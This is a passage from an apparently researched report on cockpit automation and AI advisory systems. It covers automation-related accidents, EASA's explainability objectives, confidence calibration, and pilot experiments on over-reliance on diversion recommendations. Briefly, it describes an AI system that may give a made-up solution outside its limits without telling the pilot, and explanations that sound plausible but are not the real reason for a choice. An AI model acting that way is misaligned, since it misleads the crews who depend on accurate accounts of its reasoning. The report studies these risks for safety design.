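| Confusion about modes | Autothrottle in a touchdown mode | Possibly the loss of stall protection, and the flight director's mode | Autothrottle no longer controlling speed |
| Display or system design | False height used without warning; low-speed warnings only visual | No message about unreliable airspeed; intermittent stall warning | Complex autothrottle logic |
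| Lack of practice | Stall recovery | Manual flying at high altitude | Visual approaches and manual flying |

Every cell in the table has an entry, so none of these accidents resulted from over-reliance alone. The factors also depended on each other. A pilot who misunderstands a mode has less reason to check the speed, and one with little practice takes longer to recover once the problem is obvious.

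### When crews distrust the automation

The Air France crew also made the opposite error. A correct stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither copilot ever mentioned it. They may not have noticed it among the other sounds, or they may have thought it was false, because two brief stall warnings had sounded just after the autopilot disconnected and the flight director's command to climb appeared to contradict it. BEA studied earlier cases of unreliable airspeed and found that other crews had often doubted the stall warning. The pilot flying may therefore have trusted a misleading display and disbelieved a correct alarm within the same minute. The Tupolev crew at Überlingen also did not follow a correct instruction from a machine.

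A general instruction to trust automation less would not have helped with that alarm. Still, many pilots deliberately distrust automation to stay alert. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) describes a survey of 273 pilots at a major airline, all experienced in highly automated aircraft. Some assumed that the autopilot would fail to level off at the selected altitude, and one treated it "like a bad copilot" whenever it changed modes. Others called each mode change aloud or used simpler modes that kept them busier.

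In the same survey, 85.3% of pilots said they flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed. Bhana argued that flying by hand can reduce mental workload, because an experienced pilot corrects the aircraft's path almost without thinking but has to read and interpret what the automation is doing. However, pilots in Casner and Schooler's simulator study thought ahead less when they used less automation, and one pilot in the survey engaged the autopilot to monitor better.

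### Faults that crews caught

The fault that led to the Turkish accident had occurred before, and other crews had dealt with it. In 2003, the autothrottle entered touchdown mode on two 737 flights, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. Boeing reviewed both cases in 2004, ran simulator tests, and concluded that pilots had enough warnings to intervene in time. In an incident that Boeing discussed in 2005, a false height reading made the autopilot raise the nose at 2,400 feet. The crew disconnected the autopilot and landed by hand.

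The flight data recorder of the aircraft that crashed held ten flights, including the last. The autothrottle had entered the same mode on two of the earlier nine, and both flights landed safely. Neither crew wrote a report, because the problem had not recurred on the return flight or mechanics could not reproduce it on the ground. Over ten months and 1,143 flights, the aircraft had recorded 148 false heights, but pilots reported only a few.

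Successful interventions are therefore documented much less than accidents. The Lion Air crew who stopped MCAS the day before flight 610, and the Qantas captain who recovered his A330 twice, are well known because a crash or serious injuries led to investigations. When a pilot corrects a fault in seconds and lands on time, the manufacturer may never hear of it. The Dutch Safety Board found that this under-reporting limited Boeing's ability to judge how serious the altimeter problem was. Under-reporting also makes it harder to know how often safety depends on a pilot's intervention.

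### What observers find on ordinary flights

Watching routine flights can give researchers a broader picture than studying accidents alone. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit of a normal airline flight and records the crew's errors and how the crew handles them. The airline agrees not to use the results to discipline anyone. Observers therefore see small errors that crews catch, which rarely appear in accident files.

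The most extensive official study to use such observations is *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), by an FAA-sponsored working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots. The group drew on several dozen accidents and major incidents, more than 700 incident reports from pilots, observations from about 9,000 flights, and interviews with airlines and manufacturers. These sources make up for one another's weaknesses, since accident reports are detailed but rare, pilots file many reports but only voluntarily, and observers can record what a crew did not notice.

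The working group found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and could be reluctant to intervene. Confusion about autopilot modes and errors in programming the flight management system persisted, and some pilots lacked knowledge and skill in manual flying. The group also found that pilots frequently reduce risks that equipment and procedures don't eliminate, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. A study of accidents alone would have found the over-reliance but missed most of the cases in which pilots reduced risk.

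Everyday practice can also differ from the rules that are supposed to catch errors. Turkish Airlines' manual required pilots to call out mode changes, but when investigators interviewed its 737 pilots after the crash, some said they did so and others said they only checked the display silently. The Dutch Safety Board also cited research from the late 1990s in which many crews had landed from approaches that did not meet the formal criteria. These crews had kept judging whether they could continue instead of applying the limits. A manufacturer whose safety analysis assumes a callout or a go-around is therefore relying on steps that crews do not always take.

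### The limits of accident evidence

Investigators can easily pick out the important signal because they know how the flight ended. The Turkish captain read "500 feet" aloud from the right side of a display whose left side showed a speed about 19 knots too low. But he was also finishing a checklist and teaching, and the altitude he was looking at was correct. Dekker warned that recorded actions never fully establish why people acted as they did, so several explanations can fit the same data.

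Complacency is especially hard to establish because the recorders on these aircraft did not track where the pilots looked. Investigators can show that a crew did not respond to a falling speed, but usually not how often the crew had checked it or how often a sensible crew with the same duties would have. Without that evidence, calling the crew complacent is only a judgment of them.

Accident files also lack a comparison group. Airline crews rely on automation for most of nearly every flight, including nearly every flight that crashes, so their reliance on it before a crash does not show that it raised the risk. An analyst would need to know how often crews relied on automation to the same degree and landed safely, and how often crews flying by hand got into trouble. For the 737 autothrottle fault, Boeing's figures list 12 reported activations of the touchdown mode between 1999 and July 2009,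 but the two unreported cases on a single aircraft suggest the real number was much higher. Nobody can calculate from these figures what share of crews would miss the fault.

### Accident rates while automation spread

Flying became much safer over the decades in which automation spread through airline cockpits. Fatal airliner accidents worldwide fell from about 4.2 per million flights in 1977 to fewer than 0.4 in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service. Other improvements outweighed any harm from over-reliance in that period.

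The fall does not show how much of the improvement came from automation, because engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and crew training also changed, and no airline industry kept its old cockpits for comparison. Regional differences are another reason for caution. Between 2014 and 2018, the fatal accident rate was 0.07 per million flights in Europe and 1.03 in Africa. Airlines in both regions fly highly automated aircraft, although their fleets differ, so much of this nearly fifteenfold gap probably comes from other factors, such as infrastructure, maintenance and oversight.

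Total accidents can also fall while over-reliance causes more of them. If better equipment prevents 90 accidents and over-reliance causes ten new ones, there are 80 fewer accidents overall. Automation has still improved safety, but designers could prevent the ten as well. Analysts cannot separate these two effects using accident rates. The rates have also become less useful for detecting new hazards, because US airlines went more than nine years after February 2009 without a passenger death in an accident, which left safety analysts with few domestic accidents to identify trends from.

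## What should an explanation on a cockpit display show, and when?

An explanation on a cockpit display should help the pilot judge whether to accept what an AI system recommends or does. The pilot also has to attend to the flight path, the radio and the other pilot, and some decisions leave only seconds for reading. Designers therefore have to choose a few facts, put them in order, and hold back the rest until the pilot asks.

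The most useful explanation can be a single short fact. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a message that the autothrottle was using the faulty altimeter might have helped the crew more than a full description of the autothrottle's logic. Pilots depend even more on the display when the system is a trained model. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a EUROCONTROL paper, argues that no amount of theoretical training would let pilots follow such a system's calculations without an added layer of explanation.

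### Pilots, engineers and investigators

Operational explainability means giving the pilot usable information on how an AI system reached its result. EASA treats it separately from the explanations that engineers and investigators need, because they have different questions and far more time than a pilot.

If a camera system fails to detect a small aircraft against a low sun, an engineer wants to know why. For this purpose, EASA points to the methods in EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, such as saliency maps and local approximation. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. Local approximation fits a simpler model to the original's behaviour around a single case. The pilot needs to know only that the sun is degrading the camera, so that someone looks out of the window.

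Investigators need a record of what the system did and what the pilot saw. In objective EXP-09 of its concept paper, EASA asks manufacturers to record enough data to reconstruct the system's inputs, its outputs and its interaction with the pilot. On an aircraft, the memory that holds this data has to survive a crash. ECA and IFALPA also want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what the pilot saw at any moment. A recording of the display would make this possible, but rerunning the model after an accident might not, because an updated model could generate a different explanation.

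EASA's later drafts separate explanations for pilots from explanations for other people. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that proposed Issue 03 distinguishes operational explainability from development explainability, which serves engineers, certifiers and investigators. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* reports that the draft article on human-centred design in NPA 2025-07 requires operational explainability. EASA slides from November 2025 also move an objective on interaction with AI into the explainability group, and move over-reliance to human factors.

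The sources differ more over what explanations are for. The 2024 concept paper presents them partly as a way to build pilots' trust, although EASA accepts that a warning about a malfunction will not increase it. ECA and IFALPA object to fostering trust as a "branding exercise" and want pilots to trust a system only as far as its abilities justify. EASA has since moved closer to their view, telling Halldale that explanations are meant to help operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. This is the better aim for a cockpit display, because an explanation that makes a pilot doubt a wrong recommendation is useful even though it lowers trust.

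### EASA's objectives for the pilot's explanation

| Objective | What the manufacturer should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Work out how much explanation each output needs |
| EXP-11 | Make explanations clear and unambiguous |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant, so that the pilot can judge whether a decision or action is appropriate |
| EXP-13 | Match the level of detail to the task, the situation, the pilot's expertise and the pilot's trust in the system |
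| EXP-14 | Let the pilot adjust the level of detail, where the system can be customised |
| EXP-15 | Decide when each explanation becomes available |
| EXP-16 | Let the pilot ask for an explanation or for more detail |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid |
| EXP-19 | Tell the pilot about unsafe operating conditions in time to act |

EXP-10 comes first because some outputs need little explanation. SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) describes a tool that predicts when an approach will become unstable and notifies the crew by text. Pilots in focus groups said they usually recognised an unstable approach and knew what to do. More detail about the prediction would not help a pilot who could already see the problem. The developers still had to decide how early a warning must arrive to be useful.

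EXP-12 gives designers the most practical test, which is whether the pilot can use the explanation to judge the choice. "Optimal airport selected" fails because it gives no reason to check, whereas "Nearest airport has a thunderstorm" lets the pilot look at the weather radar and disagree.

The time available and the consequences of an error are safer grounds for cutting detail from an explanation than the pilot's trust in the system. EASA suggests in EXP-13 that a pilot who trusts the system may accept less detail, while one who distrusts it may want more. A designer who followed this literally would give the least information to the pilots most likely to over-rely on the system.

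Under EXP-14, the designer could set a default level of detail, the pilot could choose one beforehand, or the system could adjust it to the situation within fixed limits. If the captain and first officer use separate settings, they could see different reasons for the same recommendation. EASA recognises a similar problem with data, since two pilots may consult different weather sources and each needs to know which one the other used.

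EASA wants the explanation to come before any action that affects the conduct of the flight. For example, if a system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because lowering the gear changes the aircraft's performance and could startle them if unannounced. Information about longer-term strategy can come while the system is acting. What pilots learn in training also helps them interpret the system in flight.

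The guidance is less consistent about emergencies. EASA expects short explanations when time is critical under EXP-13, but under EXP-15 it assumes that pilots in time-critical situations don't need an explanation until afterwards. The right answer depends on what the pilot has to decide. Pilots can follow a TCAS advisory without being given a reason, but a crew free to reject advice needs at least one reason to accept or reject it.

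EXP-19 relies on the system detecting that it has left the conditions its designers built it for. A related objective is for the system to check both the range of its inputs and their distribution. Checking the distribution matters because every input can be normal while the combination is new. A crosswind, a wet runway and a failed engine might each appear often in the training data but never together. ECA and IFALPA warn that an AI system beyond its limits may stop responding, or may offer a made-up solution without telling the pilot.

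### What an explanation can contain

Suppose a system recommends diverting to Birch, an invented airport, although another called Alder is closer. The explanation could cover seven kinds of content:

| Content | Example | Transparency level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Land soon, with a safe margin | 1 |
| Factors considered | Weather, runway length, flying time, fuel | 2 |
| Factors not considered | Sick passengers, recent runway closures | 2 |
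| Data sources | Birch weather report, 14 minutes old | 2 |
| Alternatives | Alder is closer but has a storm | 2 |
| Confidence | 96% chance that Birch's weather will allow a landing | 3 |
| Predicted outcome | Land in 26 minutes with 4.9 tonnes of fuel | 3 |

The levels come from the situation-awareness-based transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. They are unrelated to EASA's AI levels. Level 1 covers what the system is doing and trying to achieve, level 2 its reasons, and level 3 what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is. These correspond to perceiving, understanding and anticipating, the three parts of situation awareness. A designer can use the model to find what a display leaves out. A display that shows only "Divert to Birch" stops at level 1, so the pilot has to work out the reasons and consequences alone.

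The model sorts information by kind, so a designer should not treat it as a reading order. A pilot low on fuel may need to see the predicted fuel on landing before any of the reasons.

EASA's examples of relevant content for an explanation include the goal, the reasoning, the contextual factors, the trade-offs, the data sources and the assumptions behind the system's training. EASA covers confidence under a separate objective. The examples do not mention factors the system left out, which may be the most useful item for pilots because they often know things the system does not. If the display shows that the system did not consider medical needs, a captain with a sick passenger knows at once which factor to add. A display cannot list every omission, so designers should show the few that are most likely to change the answer.

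Alternatives are more useful when the display also shows what would change the recommendation. In an air traffic control example from *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026), an AI agent turns one aircraft away from another, and the explanation adds that the agent would have taken no action if the second aircraft had been ten flight levels (1,000 feet) higher. The paper also proposes circling the aircraft that influenced a decision, which a controller can take in faster than a sentence. A diversion display could similarly mark the storm that ruled out Alder.

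An explanation is useful even when the pilot already agrees with the system. According to *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), seeing how a system computed an expected answer can reduce overconfidence and help people stop fixating on that answer. When the answer is unexpected, the explanation can help them reconcile it with their own view. A display that explained only disagreements would give no explanation when the pilot and the system made the same mistake.

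### What a confidence figure has to mean

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. When the display shows 90%, the system should be right about nine times in ten.

Suppose a manufacturer tests two systems on the same 1,000 simulated diversions. Each predicts whether the weather on arrival will allow a landing, and each is right 900 times.

| System | Confidence shown | Cases | Correct predictions |
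|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1,000 | 900 |
| B | 98% | 800 | 784 |
| B | 58% | 200 | 116 |

Both systems are calibrated, but System A shows the same confidence for every prediction, so that figure cannot help a pilot decide which predictions to check. With System B, a crew that checked only the predictions marked 58% would review 84 of the 100 errors.

Calibration can also hold on average but fail for an important group of predictions. Suppose 40 of System B's 800 predictions marked 98% concern mountain airports, and only 28 of those are right. If 756 of the other 760 are right, the total is still 784 out of 800, or 98%. A pilot heading for a mountain airport would see 98% when only 70% of such predictions were right. The manufacturer would have to test such groups separately, and 40 cases would give only a rough estimate.

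The confidence figure also has to refer to something testers can observe. "90% confident in Birch" could mean that the weather at Birch will probably be suitable, that Birch is probably the best airport, or that Birch scored well in the model's ranking. Testers can compare the weather prediction with what happens, but they can rarely confirm that Birch was the best airport, because the aircraft lands at only one. The ranking score may not be a probability. A display should therefore attach the number to a particular prediction, such as whether the weather will be suitable.

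EASA's objective on confidence, EXP-04, requires an indication based on actual measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. Its wording doesn't specify how closely the indication must match the system's record. Manufacturers also need to keep checking this after a system enters service, because weather patterns, routes and procedures change. According to the SafeTeam Consortium, a UK CAA review of an assistant for air traffic controllers found no confidence intervals and no way to detect a gradual loss of accuracy.

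### Explanations that sound right but are not the reason

A faithful explanation gives the factors that produced the model's answer, while a plausible one gives reasons that make sense to a person. The two can differ when a separate program generates the explanation or when a simplified model is used in place of the original.

Suppose the system learned from past diversions and favours Birch airport because the airline has often sent aircraft there, but the display gives "long runway" as the reason. A pilot who checks will find that Birch does have a long runway, even though runway length had little to do with the choice. If Birch closed half its runway the next day, the system might still recommend it, and the pilot would have no reason to expect this.

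A faithful explanation would read "most past diversions went here". It would be less persuasive but more useful, because the pilot could see that past diversions were a poor reason to choose that airport in the current weather.

Engineers can test an explanation by changing the factor it cites and running the model again. If they shorten Birch's runway from 3,000 metres to 1,500 and its score barely moves, runway length was probably not the reason Birch was recommended. Checking only whether the recommendation changes is a weaker test, because other factors might keep Birch in first place even if runway length mattered. Engineers also have to avoid impossible combinations of inputs, because the model may behave oddly on them.

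EXP-17 requires a valid explanation for each relevant output, but EASA proposes no method of compliance for it. A regulator would need to require at least that the stated facts are true and that the result was based on them. Designers can make the second requirement easier to meet by using machine learning only where they need it. For example, if a trained model predicts the weather but ordinary arithmetic compares runway length, fuel and flying time, the display can show the actual comparison. The weather prediction would still need its own tests.

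### An engine failure with three airports

In this invented example, a twin-engine airliner is cruising with 6 tonnes of fuel when one engine fails. The crew must normally land at the nearest suitable airport. A level 1B AI system can recommend an airport, but the crew decide where to land.

| Airport | Flying time | Runway | Expected weather | Chance that weather allows a landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
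| Alder | 18 minutes | 2,300 m | Thunderstorm | 55% |
| Birch | 26 minutes | 3,000 m | Light rain | 96% |
| Cedar | 41 minutes | 3,600 m | Clear | 99% |

The display could divide the explanation as follows:

| When | What the display shows | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | The three airports on the map, with flying times; the storm near Alder; the age of each weather report | Any recommendation |
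| First minute | "Birch, 26 min. Alder closer: storm." Any warning that the system is outside its tested conditions | Percentages and the full comparison |
| When time allows | The comparison above; fuel on landing; data sources; factors not considered; what would make Alder the better choice | Technical detail for engineers |

The information shown before the failure lets the pilots form their own view while they have time. When the recommendation appears, they can compare it with that view. Experiments are needed to establish whether this improves their decisions.

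In the first minute after an engine failure, the crew have to control the aircraft and identify the failed engine. The display therefore gives one reason for not choosing the nearer airport, since that is what they are most likely to ask about. The explanation should stay clear of the engine instruments and must not hide the checklist.

Once the crew have dealt with the engine, they can open the comparison and check it. Some items are much easier to check than others.

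| Item on the display | How the crew could check it |
|---|---|
| 26 minutes to Birch | Distance and speed on the navigation display |
| 3,000-metre runway | The airport chart |
| Light rain at Birch | The controller, or the airport's recorded weather broadcast |
| 4.9 tonnes of fuel on landing | The fuel gauges and the rate of fuel use |
| Factors not considered | The crew's own knowledge of the passengers and aircraft |
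| 96% confidence | No independent check in flight |
| Storm as the reason for rejecting Alder | Weather radar for the storm; no check on whether it drove the model's choice |

A pilot can check the fuel figure in seconds. At 2.4 tonnes an hour, 26 minutes of flying uses about 1 tonne, which leaves about 5 tonnes. If the display showed 3.9, the pilot would have reason to stop and check which assumptions the system had used.

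A check is independent only if the two sources are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. An electronic chart may use the same database as the AI system, and the controller may rely on the same weather station. A match would then show only that the display had copied the data correctly.

Suppose the controller reports standing water on Birch's runway, and the crew enter this into the system, which its designers tested only on dry and wet runways. Under EXP-19, the display should withdraw the recommendation, tell the crew that the system was not tested for the conditions at Birch, and direct them to the approved landing-distance data. Lowering the confidence from 96% to something like 70% would be misleading, because the manufacturer has no test results to support either number.

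Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, which *AI human oversight* calls "solve-verify asymmetry". One radio call can confirm that Birch is open and has suitable weather. But to confirm that Birch is the best choice, the crew would have to compare all three airports themselves, and perhaps look for a fourth that the system missed. If they have time for only one check, they should ask for Birch's current weather, because the report the system used is already 14 minutes old and they will not land for another 26.

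## Do explanations help pilots judge AI advice?

Explanations usually make pilots trust an AI adviser more, but there is much less evidence that they help pilots reject bad advice. In the most relevant experiment, most pilots who received airport recommendations followed a poor one, even though the display showed how well each airport met the system's criteria. The experiments are few and small, and some recorded little more than pilots' opinions of the system.

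### Telling good reliance from bad

Researchers in this field measure trust, agreement and decision quality. Trust is how pilots say they feel about a system, and agreement is how often their final choice matches its advice. Decision quality is whether that choice was good, which researchers can judge only by a standard independent of the system. They may also measure workload and situation awareness.

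High agreement with AI advice is good if the advice is right but dangerous otherwise. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision aids in industrial work, notes that researchers have not settled on a correct acceptance rate. They therefore judge reliance by whether the advice was right and, more recently, by whether the person's own answer was right.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people judging possible attacks on drones, applies this idea by recording each person's decision before and after they see the AI system's output. It measures how often people who start with a wrong answer switch when the advice is correct, and how often people who start with the right answer keep it when the advice is wrong.

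Suppose pilots make 100 diversion decisions with an AI adviser, first without explanations and then with them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot and system both right at first | 60 | 60 |
| Pilot wrong, system right: pilot switches | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Pilot right, system wrong: pilot keeps own choice | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Final choice matches the system's | 90 | 95 |
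| Final choice is right | 88 | 89 |

In this invented example, pilots agree with the AI more often and make more right decisions, but they also follow eight of the ten wrong recommendations instead of six. An experimenter who measured only trust and agreement would report a success without detecting the two additional errors.

### A recommendation that left out the traffic

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested several kinds of advice on 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. All but two were first officers, and half had flown at least 2,500 hours. Each flew alone in a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320, with a tablet that showed nearby airports on a map and in a table. The table gave runway, weather and operational information, flying time and remaining fuel. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

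- The baseline version showed the map and table once an emergency began, with no AI support.
- The recommendation version ranked the airports after an emergency and recommended up to three. Yellow and red highlights marked criteria that an airport barely met or did not meet, and pilots could edit the criteria.
- The continuous-support version was available throughout the flight. It highlighted possible problems at each airport but never recommended or ranked any.
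- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The software used a scoring function that the researchers wrote and tuned by hand, not machine learning. It gave each airport a weighted sum of scores, and took off more for missing a criterion than it added for exceeding one. Zhang and colleagues argue that there were so many criteria that a pilot could no more work out the reason for a recommendation than with a neural network. That makes the experiment a fair test of how pilots respond to advice they cannot fully trace, but it provides less evidence about the erratic mistakes that a trained model can make on unfamiliar inputs.

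Each pilot made three decisions. In the first, an engine failed on the way from Geneva to London, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, as the software recommended. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the software recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to resist this, because four other pilots had told them beforehand that they would rather stay in Europe. But 31 pilots chose Casablanca, mainly because it was about ten minutes closer. They included seven of the eight with no AI support, so the high agreement with the software in this case doesn't show that it influenced anyone.

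In the third scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and in the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The software had no information about traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table, and they told any pilot who asked about traffic that Hanover was running out of room. The pilots who chose Hanover had therefore not considered traffic.

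| Version | Chose Hanover | Rejected Hanover because of traffic | Risk of choosing Hanover, relative to baseline (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 times (0.92 to 39.18) |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 times (0.56 to 28.40) |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 times (0.39 to 23.07) |

Only the recommendation group differed significantly from the baseline group (p = 0.02). The researchers used a one-sided test because they expected AI support to increase over-reliance; a two-sided test would give about 0.04. The confidence interval just includes 1 (no difference) because it comes from an approximation that is rough for groups of eight. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that recommendations caused over-reliance, but it cannot show whether they doubled the risk or multiplied it by 20.

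The evidence that continuous support is safer is weaker. The same one-sided test gives p = 0.16 for the recommendation group against the combined group (six pilots against three) and p = 0.30 for the recommendation group against the continuous support group (six against four). Differences this large could easily arise by chance.

Five baseline pilots and two in the recommendation group rejected Hanover because of traffic, a smaller difference than the one in Hanover choices. Two other baseline pilots avoided Hanover without thinking of traffic, because they preferred Berlin for other reasons. The two pilots in the recommendation group who rejected Hanover because of traffic had both ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options.

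#### What the highlights did

In the recommendation version, the coloured highlights served as the explanation by showing which criteria each airport met. They could not reveal a factor that the software lacked. No group received recommendations without highlights, so the experiment does not show whether the highlights increased or reduced over-reliance.

The continuous-support group gives some reason to think explanations could make pilots' judgement worse. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, with braking conditions of "medium to good", and the software marked this in red. Baseline pilots saw the same words without the colour and either dismissed them in a short comment or did not mention them. Many pilots who saw the red found it hard to ignore, although they too thought the runway was fine. One said that red "doesn't look so good" and that this had led them to consider Hanover. The highlight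 was accurate in that Berlin did miss one of the software's criteria, but it made a trivial problem look serious.

Pilots also read meaning into the absence of a highlight. Some who already had an airport in mind felt that their choice was confirmed when that airport had no highlight. This is risky unless the software covers everything important.

#### Decision times

In the engine-failure scenario, decisions were faster with all three kinds of support than with the baseline. The average saving was 85 seconds with recommendations (95% confidence interval −4 to 174), 99 seconds with continuous support (10 to 188) and 119 seconds with both (30 to 208). The saving with recommendations is uncertain because its interval includes zero.

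In the medical emergency, the combined group decided 82 seconds faster than the recommendation group, though the interval for this difference also includes zero (−6 to 170). Pilots in the combined group had often picked out Casablanca during normal flight in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots who had only recommendations had to check them first. In the airport-closure scenario, which had no time pressure, decision times did not differ significantly.

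Pilots were never significantly faster with recommendations alone than with continuous support, and they were slightly slower in the first two scenarios. A recommendation saves little time if the pilot then has to check it.

#### What pilots wanted to know

Seventeen of the 32 pilots asked exactly what the system took into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach or whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it recommended a particular airport, four asked how it weighted the criteria, and four asked why it highlighted something. Most research on explainable AI addresses questions about how a model works, which these pilots asked much less often.

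A display that showed what the system had left out would answer the more common question. But the researchers had told the pilots in general terms that the software ignored anything outside the table, and six of the eight pilots who received recommendations still overlooked traffic. A specific line beside the recommendation, such as "Traffic not considered", might work better because the pilot would read it while deciding, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

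Pilots could also edit the criteria to see how the recommendations changed. Some relaxed the criteria until the software recommended the airport they already preferred, then took the result as confirmation. One pilot could not get the software to recommend his preferred airport, which made him reconsider.

The setting limits how far the results apply to airlines. A second pilot might have brought up traffic, and the simulator lacked some of the tools crews normally use. The researchers also judged pilots' reasoning from what they said aloud and did not measure workload or situation awareness separately.

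### Advice that arrives first

Zhang and colleagues attribute over-reliance to the direction in which pilots reason. Pilots can reason forward from the facts to an airport, or backward from the recommended airport by looking for a reason to reject it. When they reason backward, they can easily miss factors that the recommendation was not based on.

Layton, Smith and McCoy had found signs of this 30 years earlier. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), they asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights around bad weather and other problems. Three groups of ten pilots each used a different version of a planning tool. With the first version, pilots sketched routes and the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. With the second, they could also set limits, such as no more than light turbulence, and ask for the shortest route that met them. The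 third did all this and also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

The researchers designed one of the four cases so that the computer would give poor advice. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it could recommend a route that was safe only if the storms moved exactly as predicted. Pilots know that forecasts can be wrong. In another case, a pilot sketching his own route adjusted it because he thought a storm might move farther south than forecast. A pilot with the automatic version began that case by evaluating the computer's proposed route.

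These two pilots illustrate the difference but don't prove it. Stronger support comes from *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, which compared three versions of a flight-planning tool with 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. A recommendation that came early in people's own evaluation affected how they assessed the situation as well as how they compared the options. A poor recommendation could strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

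The software left out traffic in one line of research and forecast uncertainty in the other, though pilots ordinarily consider both. Layton and colleagues gave pilots the weather maps in every version of the tool, so access to the underlying data was evidently not enough to protect them.

### Reasons that raise trust and reduce checking

Advice can also fail because pilots ignore it. NASA's Emergency Landing Planner ranks runways by the risk of flying to them and landing. In an earlier NASA simulator study, the planner generally helped pilots make faster and better decisions in very poor weather. But many pilots preferred long runways even when a shorter one had better weather and wind, and those who chose a worse option for its longer runway tended to crash. An explanation that persuaded them to take the shorter runway would have been valuable.

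*An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) tested whether explanations would increase trust in the planner. Twelve commercial pilots worked through six diversions on slides, with no flying to do. In two diversions, they saw basic information about each option. In two more, they also saw the planner's estimate of the chance of landing on the first attempt. In the remaining two, they saw both the estimate and the reasons for it, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing.

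Pilots' trust was significantly higher when they saw the reasons than when they saw only basic information. Their ratings of how safe each option was also moved closer to the planner's. Neither workload nor the pilots' confidence in their own choices changed significantly. All 12 pilots preferred the version with reasons, and one said it had helped him catch something he would otherwise have missed.

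In three of the scenarios, the pilots knew something important that the planner did not, such as that a passenger was ill. A pilot who used this knowledge should often have ranked the options differently from the planner. The researchers compared the two rankings using a correlation in which 1 means the same order:

| | Basic information | Added estimate | Added estimate and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
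| Pilots and planner had the same information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Pilots knew something the planner did not | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The second row is the most relevant to over-reliance. When pilots saw reasons, their rankings moved towards those of a planner that lacked a relevant fact. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing. The change was not statistically significant, and the pilots may instead have disagreed about how much the extra fact mattered. The result is a warning of possible over-reliance, which a larger experiment could test.

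In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues describe a follow-up experiment that measured what pilots did as well as how they felt. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators who had to find airports for six aircraft at a time, under time pressure. A version of the same planner recommended an airport for each aircraft, again showing basic information alone, with an estimate added, or with an estimate and reasons added.

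Trust rose again, and pilots checked less. They looked up the airport's weather or approach charts for 62% to 65% of recommendations when given basic information, but for 28% to 44% when given an estimate, with or without reasons. Checking fell about as much when pilots saw only the estimate, without reasons that could have replaced the lookup, so they seem to have relied on the planner's conclusion.

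Agreement did not rise by a statistically significant amount with transparency, although the paper's abstract describes it as rising. Pilots already followed between 73% and 95% of recommendations, which left little room for an increase. The planner's recommendation was also always the best available by its own calculations, so pilots were not penalized for checking less. The experiment shows that explanations can save pilots work, but it cannot show whether pilots would have caught an error.

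A study at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) found a different result for trust. In *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, Ternus (2024) tested a simulated adviser that warned pilots about weather, runway closures and other changes along the route. Nine pilots could open extra pages showing the source of a message, the system's confidence and details of each airport, while nine others could not. The trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups, except on one question in the second of two flights. Pilots with the extra pages gave a higher rating for having enough information to trust the system adequately (3.8 against 2.7 on a five-point scale).

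One significant answer among so many questions could be due to chance. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) describes a comparison of two versions of the same system, possibly using the same data. It concludes that transparency helped pilots assess whether their trust was appropriate without necessarily increasing that trust, which would be better than simply raising it. But pilots' saying they have enough information does not establish that they do, and the 2024 test did not systematically compare their judgements with right and wrong advice.

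In their comments, the pilots said they valued the source of each message most, and several wanted a link to the original report and the time of the latest update. They were unsure what to do with the confidence level. Several forgot they could open the explanation page until someone reminded them. Pilots may therefore not read an explanation they have to request, even in a quiet simulator.

### Advice the pilot has to ask for

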